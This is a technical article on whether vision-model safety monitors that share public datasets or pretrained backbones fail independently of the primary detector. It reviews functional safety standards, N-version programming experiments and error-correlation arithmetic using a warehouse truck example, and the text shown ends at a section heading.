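# Vision models built on shared datasets and backbones: error independence and safety certification

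## What independence means when one vision model checks another

A computer-vision model uses camera images to infer what is in a scene, for example that a person is standing at a certain spot, and it is sometimes wrong. Machines that can hurt people therefore often carry a monitor, a component that must detect when the primary model, whose output the machine acts on, is wrong and then trigger a safe reaction. The monitor can itself be a vision model. It is useful only if it works when the primary model fails. Safety engineers call this property independence, but the word has several meanings, and two models can be independent in one sense and not in another.

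For example, an automated truck might move pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The truck slows or stops when its primary model, a person detector, reports someone ahead. A second person detector, from a different supplier, acts as the monitor. It has its own camera and computer, and the truck brakes if the monitor reports a person whom the primary model has not reported. The two suppliers have never exchanged code, but both started with the same freely available network and trained it further on the same public photographs of people.

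### How two suppliers end up with related models

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software compares the network's output for each image with a label, which is a person's record of the right answer, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. For a network that detects people, the label is a box around every person in the picture. Developers rarely need to train from scratch, because they can start with a network that someone else has already trained on a very large general collection of images, a step called pretraining. They keep the backbone, the part that turns an image into features, which are a list of numbers that summarises the image's content. They then attach a smaller part for their own task and continue training on their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

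The newly trained part of a model can be tiny. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned image classifiers by adding a single trainable layer of 64 nodes to public networks with between 3.4 million and 144 million parameters.

Suppliers reuse public datasets largely to avoid the cost of labelling their own. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimate that labelling one road image takes 5 minutes for simple boxes and up to 90 minutes if the annotator outlines every object. At the German wages they assumed, that costs about €0.78 to €22.50 an image, or €78,000 to €2.25 million for 100,000 images. Suppliers also have a technical reason to reuse public backbones. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation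 Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, report that networks trained on limited datasets typically fail to produce features rich enough for complex road scenes. A supplier that rejects public backbones on principle may well ship a worse detector.

Li and his co-authors, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, treat the same habit as a build-up of risk. Models that vendors train on ImageNet or COCO, two widely used public image collections, are likely to make correlated errors even if their architectures are quite different, and a defect in a pretrained network probably passes to every model fine-tuned from it. Two models' common origin is any images, labels, data filter or pretrained weights from which they both derive, and the truck's two detectors have a great deal of it.

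### Three meanings of independence

*Organisational independence* concerns people and procedures. Different companies or teams do the work, and neither copies from the other. Standards also use the word in this sense for assessors. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, requires more independence from assessors as the risk and the target safety integrity level rise, according to the certification body Intertek (2026).

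*Freedom from interference* means that a crash, an overload or a corrupted message in one component does not cause the other to fail. Separate computers and power supplies do much to prevent such failures from spreading, and they also remove some shared causes of failure, such as a blown fuse that would have disabled both components.

Two failures are *statistically independent* if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. For the truck, this means that the monitor's miss rate is no higher for people the primary model has missed than for people in general.

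The vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses "independence" for two different things. As Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces it, the term means the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, "or organizational separation of the parties performing an action". Freedom from interference is a narrower condition. According to exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, which works from the 2011 edition, it rules out only cascading failures, where one element's failure causes another's. Two elements can therefore be free from interference and still have common cause failures, where a single cause defeats both directly. The engineering paper *Independence and Non-interference* (2009) makes the same distinction and says full independence matters most between a function and the mechanism that guards it, such as the truck's monitor.

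Suppose a worker in a hooded coat kneels beside a stack of shrink-wrapped pallets, and the public photographs used to train the shared backbone contain hardly anyone in that posture. The backbone produces much the same features for the worker as for the wrapped goods, and both detectors report an empty aisle. This can happen even though no fault has spread between their computers and the suppliers' engineers have never met. Separate cameras don't help, because both capture the same unusual posture clearly. The monitor might miss 1% of people overall but half of those the primary model misses, and the protection it adds depends on the second figure.

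An assessor who reads the contracts and wiring diagrams will find nothing wrong with this truck. Those documents are good evidence of organisational independence and freedom from interference, but they contain almost no information about which people the two detectors miss. In small-scale tests, Gottschalk and co-authors found clearly correlated errors even between networks that they had kept separate in data, architecture and training.

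### When a monitor has failed

A monitor can work without a vision model. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone: a laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the braking distance. This is not enough when the right reaction depends on what the obstacle is. A simple laser signal cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Designers therefore use cameras and trained models for the monitor too, which raises the question of whether the monitor and the model it checks have a common origin.

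If the monitor is a second detector, as on the truck, it fails when it misses the same person as the primary model. Whether two failures coincide therefore depends on whether they are counted by image or by person. Suppose an image shows two workers, and the primary model misses the left one while the monitor misses the right one. This is a coincident failure if counted by image but not if counted by person, and the truck brakes because the monitor has reported the worker the primary model missed.

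An input monitor estimates whether the current image resembles the primary model's training images, rather than looking for people. It raises an alarm if the image is too different. Keser and colleagues build one by passing the training images through a public pretrained network with fixed weights and fitting a statistical description to the resulting features (in the simplest version, their average). The monitor scores each new image by how well it fits this description and treats any image that scores below a chosen threshold as unfamiliar.

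This kind of monitor fails when it raises no alarm while the primary model is wrong. That can happen even when its calculation is correct because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some familiar images lead to errors and some unfamiliar ones are harmless. They would judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. Shared training data can also cause a less obvious failure. Keser and colleagues deliberately fit the monitor to the primary model's own training set, since it should measure departure from that set. But if the people who labelled those images left out everyone standing on a ladder, the primary model learns to ignore people on ladders, and the monitor treats images of them as normal.

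*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for scoring such monitors: the safety gained, the hazard that remains with the monitor in place, and the availability lost to its interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies them to a camera system for landing aircraft. The detector made errors on roughly 20% of the images. All the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3. They missed the rest, which a count of alarms alone would not have revealed.

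### N-version programming and the 1986 experiment

Software engineers debated this question long before fine-tuned vision models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the programs run side by side and vote on the result. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, trace its development and note a later distinction between letting teams differ by chance and forcing them to use different algorithms. The idea came from hardware, where parts wear out more or less independently, so adding a spare greatly improves reliability. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this reasoning does not directly carry over to software, because software faults are design mistakes.

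Some early applications worked more like the truck than like a vote. In the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, two programs ran on separate microprocessors, and the system disconnected after a delay if they differed by more than a set threshold. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

The method rested on what Algirdas Avizienis, its best-known advocate, called its "fundamental conjecture": that programs written separately would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same moment. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the strict form of that assumption, statistical independence, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen, all from one specification for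 a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs, and any output that differed from that of a carefully checked reference program counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs with coincident failures would have been about 126, as calculated from the paper's test statistic (z = 100.51). Coincident failures were therefore roughly ten times as common as expected under independence, and Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level.

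Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

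Advocates of the method blamed the students' working practices. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion with a different set of programs. They also explained that different faults can cause programs to fail together. Many of the coincident failures came from mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs that the same inputs happened to trigger. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from those faults that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce coincident failures.

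Redundancy still helped in the experiment. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.0007, while a group of three with a vote failed at 0.00004, about seventeen times less often. The experimenters said at the time that their results did not prove redundancy useless, but the results did show that its benefit cannot be calculated by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify that assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

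*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the study with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 generated programs, 48 passed the entry test. These produced 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting again reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 to 131. (The paper reports that 24 programs in the original study failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.) Ron and colleagues list the AI systems' overlapping training text as a confounder, so the result cannot show how much of the excess in coincident failures came from shared training and how much from a hard specification.

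### From written programs to trained models

The central lesson, that separate development is no evidence of independent failure, also applies to the truck. So does one of Knight and Leveson's explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. A worker half hidden behind a rack in bad light is hard for any camera-based detector to see, whatever its backbone, so even two detectors with no common origin can be expected to miss some of the same people.

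The size of the effect in Knight and Leveson's experiment does not carry over to vision models. The students shared a specification, a programming language (Pascal) and a small comparison routine, but they wrote the rest themselves. Two vision suppliers can start from the same weights, which is closer to two programs calling one faulty library than to two programmers making the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's team also located all 45 faults in the source code and corrected them, whereas a detector that misses kneeling workers has no faulty line to correct, and no complete specification that would define a fault. Counting failures takes more work too, because a person has to supply the right answer for each photograph by hand, while the 1986 experiment had a reference program that supplied a million right answers.

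Comparing outputs also protects the truck less than it protects the A310. Two programs that fail together can still give different wrong answers, and comparing their outputs will then expose the problem. When two detectors both miss the kneeling worker, they agree that the aisle is empty, so there is no disagreement to make the truck brake.

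## Finding out what independence the safety standards require

An assessor may ask the warehouse truck's engineer for different things depending on the kind of failure. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, occur at rates that engineers can estimate from experience, so standards set numerical targets for them. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and only a change there removes it. That definition comes from IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, repeats it. Engineers have no table of failure rates for design mistakes, so the standards rely mostly on disciplined development, review and analysis to control them.

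When both detectors miss the kneeling worker, the failure is systematic. It will happen again whenever they receive the same image, even if the hardware is replaced. The claim that one detector can check the other therefore falls mainly under rules about process and analysis, few of which require a count of actual failures.

Standards also grade how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, ISO 26262 has automotive levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, and ISO 13849-1 has performance levels from a to e, all listed from least to most demanding. A second channel can let a designer reach a high grade with parts that would individually qualify for a lower one.

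### IEC 61508: sufficient independence

Clause 7.4.2.3 in Part 2 of IEC 61508 covers systems that combine safety functions with other functions. The designer must treat everything as safety-related unless the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent, meaning that a failure of a non-safety function does not cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. A note adds that the probability of a dependent failure must be low enough compared with the highest safety integrity level involved. The designer must document how the system achieves this independence and why the method is adequate.

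*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies the clause to a learned model with an external monitor. Engineers carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail and what would follow. They also look for common cause and cascading failures and remove the causes. The learned model then counts as non-safety-related, and the monitor takes on the full integrity level the model would otherwise have needed.

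This works well if engineers can verify the monitor by conventional means, as they can with a laser and a braking-distance calculation, but the truck's monitor is another learned detector. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that such components cannot directly meet the functional safety standards, because their outputs can be wrong even when the developers have followed a reliable process. Transferring the full level from one detector to the other therefore does not solve the problem.

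Part 2 also rates elements by systematic capability, the degree of confidence in the measures taken against systematic faults. Two elements with the same rating can together count as one step higher if a systematic fault in one of them cannot by itself cause the safety function to fail. The designer must justify their independence with a common cause failure analysis and may take the step only once, so adding a third and fourth detector would not raise the rating further.

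IEC 61508 quantifies common cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. The method in Part 6 for estimating this factor applies only to hardware. The designer answers a checklist covering items such as cable separation, diverse components, staff training and environmental testing, and the answers determine the factor. They do not have to run both channels on the same inputs and count how often the channels fail together.

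For software, Part 3 distinguishes between diverse programs written to the same safety requirements and functionally diverse programs written to different ones. This distinction is hard to apply to learned models because, according to TR 5469, the choice of training data largely replaces a formal specification of how a model should behave. On that reading, two detectors trained on the same photographs implement the same specification, with the same omissions, even if they come from different suppliers.

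### ISO 26262: decomposition and dependent failure analysis

Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a vehicle developer splits one safety requirement into two redundant requirements with lower grades. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. The developer can also assign one requirement QM (ordinary quality management, with no safety grade) if the other keeps the full ASIL D. The element that implements each requirement must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two elements must be sufficiently independent. Morikawa and Matsubara knew of no other way in the standard to lower a learned component's ASIL once the hazard analysis is complete.

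Using two ASIL B detectors in place of one ASIL D detector would save a lot, but the substitution depends entirely on the claim that the two are independent. According to Part 9, duplicating a device or a program does not generally justify a lower grade, because the copies have the same systematic faults. Two detectors fine-tuned from one backbone fall between copies and separate designs, so a dependent failure analysis must determine whether they are different enough to justify the lower grade.

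In that analysis, developers look for common cause and cascading failures between the two elements. They judge whether each one is plausible and, if it is, remove its cause or add a measure to control it. The standard does not require them to calculate a rate. The 2018 edition lists several classes of coupling as prompts, including shared resources, shared information inputs, components of identical type and systematic coupling, such as through common development tools. An analyst could reasonably place a shared backbone under identical components or systematic coupling. But a team used to looking for common power supplies, clocks and compilers could work through every class without asking where the weights came from.

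This omission is more likely because the work is split between two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector that runs exactly as built and still misses a kneeling worker has not malfunctioned in that sense, and the vehicle industry treats the miss as a performance limitation under ISO 21448. One team may therefore complete the dependent failure analysis for the electronics and conventional software while another examines each detector's limitations separately, and neither checks whether the detectors share limitations.

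Morikawa and Matsubara avoid the gap by treating a wrong output as a component failure. ISO 26262 classifies a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe, with no further measures needed. They suggest that the same classification might apply to the wrong outputs of three or more redundant learned components, provided the components have either different kinds of input, or different models, training data and development teams. They point out that the standard attaches no failure-rate criterion to this classification. They also assume that the components fail independently, which is what the truck's engineer has to show.

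### ISO 13849-1: a score out of 100

ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine control systems, so it is the closest match for a warehouse truck. Category 2 has a single channel that test equipment checks, and Categories 3 and 4 generally use two channels. For all three, the designer scores the measures against common cause failure and needs at least 65 points out of 100. The 2015 edition distributes the points as follows.

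| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and the like | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of failure modes | 5 |
| Training of designers | 5 |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration and humidity | 10 |

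A designer who claims no points for diversity can still score 80, so two copies of one network running on well-separated, well-shielded computers would pass comfortably. This is reasonable for a checklist about electronics, since ISO 13849-1 has separate requirements for how developers write and test software. But the score is evidence about hardware and design practice, and an assessor should not accept it as evidence that two detectors miss different people.

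### Rail and aviation

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, describes an arrangement much like the truck's. In reactive fail-safety, one item performs the function and a second, independent item detects a dangerous fault quickly enough to force a safe state. In composite fail-safety, at least two independent items must agree before the system does anything potentially dangerous. The applicant must rule out physical and functional influences that could defeat this independence, set out the reasoning in a safety case, and submit it to an independent assessor. The evidence is mostly design analysis, supported by equipment tests.

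Aircraft developers follow ARP4754B, which assigns each function or item a development assurance level, a grade for how rigorous its development must be. Independence can justify a lower level for some members of a redundant set. The guideline distinguishes functional independence, where the functions have different requirements, from item development independence, where developers build the items differently enough to make a common mistake unlikely. The truck's two detectors have the same job and much the same requirements, so in aviation their developers could hardly claim functional independence. They would have to argue that the detectors were developed differently and support this with a common mode analysis, which looks for single errors that affect several items. A shared backbone is clearly relevant to that analysis, but the evidence would again concern design and process.

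### The eight kinds of diversity in TR 5469

These standards predate deep learning or were written with conventional electronics and software in mind. TR 5469 was the first attempt by ISO and IEC to connect functional safety with AI in general. When it was published in January 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the report's guidance is not mandatory, but that courts and other outside bodies treat such documents as the profession's view of good practice. A supplier who ignores the report may therefore have to explain why.

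The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the document without changes, and the full text is available as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The document allows a monitor to use AI, but the developer should then justify the design by considering how independent the monitor is from the primary system. It does not specify how much independence is enough. To make systematic failures less likely in redundant AI components, it recommends diversity and lists eight kinds. The table compares them with the truck.

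| Diversity in TR 5469 | The truck's two detectors |
|---|---|
| Different teams | Yes, two suppliers |
| Separate labelling rules | No, the public photographs came with one set of labels |
| Different problem formulations | No, both look for people |
| Different training data | No, at least for the public photographs |
| Diverse hardware | Separate computers, possibly of the same type |
| Diversity of sensing | No, two ordinary cameras |
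| Diverse self-check or self-validation methods | Unknown |
| Diversity of the AI technology itself | Perhaps in the newly trained parts, but the backbone is the same |

The truck does badly on this list, which usefully covers data and labels that the older checklists leave out. But the list doesn't adequately cover pretrained weights. If each supplier replaced the public photographs with its own, labelled under its own rules, the engineer could answer yes to both lines about data, even though the two backbones would still come from one pretraining run on one collection of images. The list leaves unclear whether pretraining images count as training data, and whether two detectors on one backbone use different AI technology. It also doesn't weight the items or set a minimum number that must be met. Whether these kinds of diversity reduce coincident failures is a separate question that has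 to be tested by experiment.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a slide presentation from November 2022, contains the same eight items from the draft, but its guidance on when to use redundancy differs from the published report's. In the slides, redundant learned models with a vote are for cases where the designer has neither a safe non-AI backup nor a known set of safe actions, and the system may also need a "safety reserve". The published report lists redundancy as one of three options, without that condition, and according to a note, one of them is sufficient. A designer can therefore cite the final text in support of redundant models even where a conventional backup would be possible.

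### Training data elsewhere in TR 5469

TR 5469 addresses the problem of common origin more directly in an annex on how each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI. According to the annex, developers building a monitor that differs from the function it monitors should consider diversity in the training data as well as in the algorithms. Formally, though, the annex covers only Class I technology, meaning AI that can comply with existing functional safety standards. The report treats data-driven models, such as deep vision networks, as the main challenge and places them largely in Class II.

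TR 5469's most direct remark about shared data concerns back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two versions of a system on the same inputs and check one version's answers against the other's, so that they don't have to label every test image by hand. According to TR 5469, this method will probably fail when both versions are trained on data from the same source. The tests are then unlikely to show that the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis and the reasonable variations of each. The same objection applies to agreement between a primary model and its monitor in service, but TR 5469 does not extend it to that case.

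Two of its suggestions even point the other way. It describes N-version programming for neural networks as training several models independently, so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. This repeats Avizienis's conjecture but omits the evidence against it from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The report also lists, as a possible monitor, a simpler secondary network trained on the primary model's output, which developers use with labelled data to predict how confident they can be in the primary model. Such a monitor may be useful, but by construction it shares an origin with the model it checks.

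The report discusses public pretrained networks as a security risk. Attackers can change a network's output by altering an image too slightly for people to notice, and the altered images often cause errors in other networks too, including some with different architectures. According to the report, the wide availability of pretrained models in "model zoos" makes such attacks more practical. The report does not extend this point to ordinary images that cause errors in several related networks without an attacker.

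In one place, TR 5469 does call for evidence about failures themselves. It says that a developer who relies on redundant networks in a safety argument should demonstrate, through simulation, that they have no common cause failures. This is the closest any of these documents comes to calling for the evidence the truck's engineer needs. But the report sets no number of test cases, level of statistical confidence or acceptable rate of coincident failures for this purpose. No finite set of simulations can prove that common cause failures are completely absent. Simulated scenes will reveal the problem with the kneeling worker only if someone includes that posture and the simulator renders it realistically. In its advice on virtual testing, the report does recommend checking how well simulated results match real ones.

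### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects to TR 5469's general picture of an AI component. The report describes a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model and some inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm as ordinary software, like a program library, that engineers can often handle under IEC 61508. Ladkin tests this picture on adaptive control systems, such as a neural network that helped control a modified F-15 flown by NASA, partly so that the pilot could keep flying normally after losing control surfaces. The network outputs commands to the aircraft rather than predictions, and the controller is one of the main influences on safety. He concludes that the report's approach does not fit such systems, and adds that the report never defines "model" or "algorithm" in its list of terms.

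The criticism applies only weakly to the truck. A person detector takes in an image and returns a prediction, which fits the report's description far better than a flight controller does, and Ladkin does not discuss the diversity list. He proposes that assessors judge a model by its precision, accuracy and traceability (whether it can produce a chain of reasoning for an answer). All three describe a single model. Two detectors could both score well on accuracy and still make their remaining errors on exactly the same people, so an assessor using his criteria would also need a measure that compares the detectors.

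### ISO/PAS 8800 and reused weights

For road vehicles, the more specific document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, December 2024). It contains requirements, not just guidance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists many of them. Developers must define architectural or development measures that reduce the risk from AI errors and argue that the chosen combination is effective. A redundant channel could be one such measure. They must also analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, find the root causes and specify countermeasures.

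These requirements give an assessor some grounds to ask about shared errors. If a developer offers a second detector as protection against the first one's errors, the argument that it works ought to cover errors that both make. If the root cause of a dataset's weakness lies in a public collection, the analysis ought to identify every component trained on that collection. The requirements that Hawkins lists do not state either step explicitly, and they do not mention independence between channels.

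His example shows how easy it is to overlook the question. A team builds a road-sign detector and, to save computing costs, starts with the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. The team reasons that the two vehicles meet similar scenes, so the old weights are close to those the new detector needs. It continues training with images from a set of about 52,000 taken on German roads, after removing signs that do not occur in Britain. People who took no part in development then assemble the verification images, which makes the testers organisationally independent of the developers. The vehicle has several parallel information channels, but the example includes no check on whether another channel uses a network with the same ancestry.

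The team justifies reusing the weights by considering whether they suit the new task, but a safety analyst would also need to know what else uses them. Hawkins states that his example does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so the specification may still cover this point.

### New standards and regulations

Several of these documents are changing, and an engineer starting a project in late 2026 may face different rules at certification.

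The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. Part 1 sets requirements for terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, to be used alongside the applicable functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, covers guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The text can still change at this stage. The move from guidance to requirements matters more than the schedule, because developers will have to address the diversity list if it moves into Part 1 as a requirement.

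ISO/PAS 8800 may also become a series. ISO's *New work items* (2026) includes a February 2026 proposal for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts.

The IEC 61508 clauses described above come from the second edition, published in 2010. Its software tables contain entries on AI for fault correction and on dynamic reconfiguration, which Morikawa and Matsubara read as advice against using learned components for either purpose. TR 5469 reported in 2024 that both entries were under review for future editions. An assessor should therefore check which edition a certificate refers to and whether a third edition has replaced the clauses the certificate relies on.

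In aviation, SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Egawa and Mariani listed it in 2022 under its earlier designation, AS6983. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025, as NPA 2025-07. The proposal indicates what the agency will ask applicants about, although it does not bind them.

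The next change with a fixed date is the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which affects the truck and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an outside assessment body for safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving and relies on machine learning. The wording doesn't settle whether this includes a detector whose weights the supplier fixes before delivery. The regulation states safety objectives and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, so it contains no test of whether two detectors are independent.

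### Shared datasets, backbones and numerical limits

None of the published standards and regulations discussed here is known to name a shared public dataset or a shared pretrained backbone as a common cause of failure between two channels. TR 5469 comes closest, with its advice to diversify training data and its remark about back-to-back testing. None of these documents is known to set a maximum error correlation (ρ), which is the Pearson correlation between two yes/no variables that record whether each model failed on an input. It is 0 if the failures are statistically independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

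That does not exempt the truck, because common cause failure analysis under IEC 61508 and dependent failure analysis under ISO 26262 cover common causes of any kind, including a shared backbone with a blind spot. An assessor can insist that the analysis include it, but the assessor has to raise the question, because an engineer who fills in only the standard checklists may never consider it. The two may then disagree about what counts as an adequate answer.

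The only numerical limit on dependence is indirect and comes from IEC 61508, which compares the probability of dependent failures with the safety integrity level. For a SIL 2 function in continuous use, the target is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limits how often the two detectors may fail together when someone is in the truck's path. To turn it into a limit on correlation, the engineer also needs to know how often each detector fails and how often the truck meets a person.

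## Calculating what correlated errors do to the combined failure rate

An engineer can turn SIL 2's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours into a limit on correlation by using each detector's miss rate and how often people step into the truck's path. Suppose each of the truck's two detectors misses one person in 1,000, and someone steps into the truck's path once every 100 hours. Both detectors may then miss at most 1 in 10,000 of these people, even if nothing else on the truck fails dangerously.

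A systematic failure recurs every time the same image does, but engineers can still give it a probability because nobody can predict which image will come next. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure. The failures still arrive at random, so engineers need probabilities for them just as they do for failures of worn-out relays. Each probability applies only to a particular system in a particular environment. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 in a bright warehouse may miss far more in a cold store where everyone wears a hood.

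### The joint failure probability

Let F₁ be 1 if the primary model fails on an input and 0 otherwise, and let F₂ record the same for the monitor. If both models fail with probability p, each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The product F₁F₂ is 1 only when both fail, so its mean is the probability of a coincident failure. The error correlation is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations:

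ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives the joint failure probability:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gottschalk and colleagues approximate this as p² + ρp, because 1 − p is almost 1 for any model good enough for a safety system. The results for p = 0.001 are below.

| Error correlation ρ | Both models fail | Chance that the monitor fails, given that the primary model has |
|---|---|---|
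| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 11 in a million | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 600 in a million | 0.6 |

The last column is the joint probability divided by p, which equals p + ρ(1 − p). When p is much smaller than ρ, this is approximately ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, the monitor therefore catches only about 40% of the primary model's misses, whether each model misses one person in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

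A correlation of 0.01, negligible in many fields, makes coincident failures eleven times as common as they would be if the detectors were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for small classifiers trained on separate data, the pair would miss 600 times in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single detector. To stay within the truck's allowance of 1 in 10,000, ρ can be at most about 0.1. If people stepped out every hour instead, the allowance would shrink to 1 in a million, and even two independent detectors would use all of it.

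Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the detectors. If both miss rates fall tenfold, independent detectors fail together a hundred times less often, but detectors with ρ fixed at 0.01 do so only about eleven times less often.

The two models rarely have exactly the same failure rate. For rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Unequal rates also limit how large ρ can be. If the primary model misses 1 person in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100, ρ cannot exceed about 0.31, and at that value the monitor misses everyone the primary model misses. An assessor who took 0.31 for a moderate correlation would approve a useless monitor. It is safer to ask for both ρ and the monitor's miss rate on the people the primary model misses.

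Negative correlation can lower the combined failure rate much less than positive correlation can raise it. When each model misses 1 person in 1,000, the lowest possible ρ is about −0.001, where the two models never fail together. Compared with independence, that removes one coincident failure per million people, whereas positive correlation can add up to 999.

### Independence as a planning assumption

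Independence is useful partly because it reduces testing. If two models fail independently, a developer can test each against a much looser target than the combined system has to meet, then multiply their failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to prove directly that a car drives more safely than a human. In their most favourable scenario, using two independent models reduces that to about 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between the models' errors raises it to about 37 billion.

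Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use the same shortcut in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, in an example from BMW's work on automated driving. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the small sample, and assuming independence, they calculate that the combination fails in about 11 encounters per million. Demonstrating the same failure rate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

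If each pair of sensors had a ρ of just 0.01, the combined failure rate would be roughly three to six times higher, depending on how often all three missed together. Werling and colleagues assume independence as a first assumption because a camera, a lidar and a radar work on different physical principles. That justification does not apply to the truck's engineer, who has two ordinary cameras that work on the same principle.

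### Comparison with the beta factor

When failures are rare, ρ plays much the same role as β in IEC 61508. If a share β of each channel's failures also disables the other channel, both fail with a probability of about βp, just as two models fail together with a probability of about ρp. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work on hardware that had some data for β values between 0.07 and 0.4. That work considers a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. To meet that target, each component could fail about 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only about 5 times with realistic common causes.

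The beta factor is only an analogy for ρ, and an engineer should not use it as an estimate of ρ. The method in IEC 61508-6 is meant for random hardware failures, and its checklist answers have almost nothing to do with which people two detectors miss. If the checklist gave the truck a β of 5%, the engineer would expect about 50 coincident failures in a million, but if ρ were 0.6, there would be 600.

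The two numbers also measure different things. The beta factor covers failures with a shared cause, while ρ reflects everything that makes two models fail on the same inputs, including how difficult those inputs are. A broken relay stays broken until someone replaces it, but two detectors that both miss a kneeling worker may work correctly on the next image.

One of Littlewood's doubts about the beta factor does apply to ρ. Engineers who use a fixed β assume that as components improve, common failures become rarer at the same pace as other failures. But common faults may be different in kind, so extra work on each channel could leave them in place and β would rise. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. A correlation measured on early versions of the truck's detectors may therefore not hold for later, more accurate ones.

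### Why separately built versions fail together

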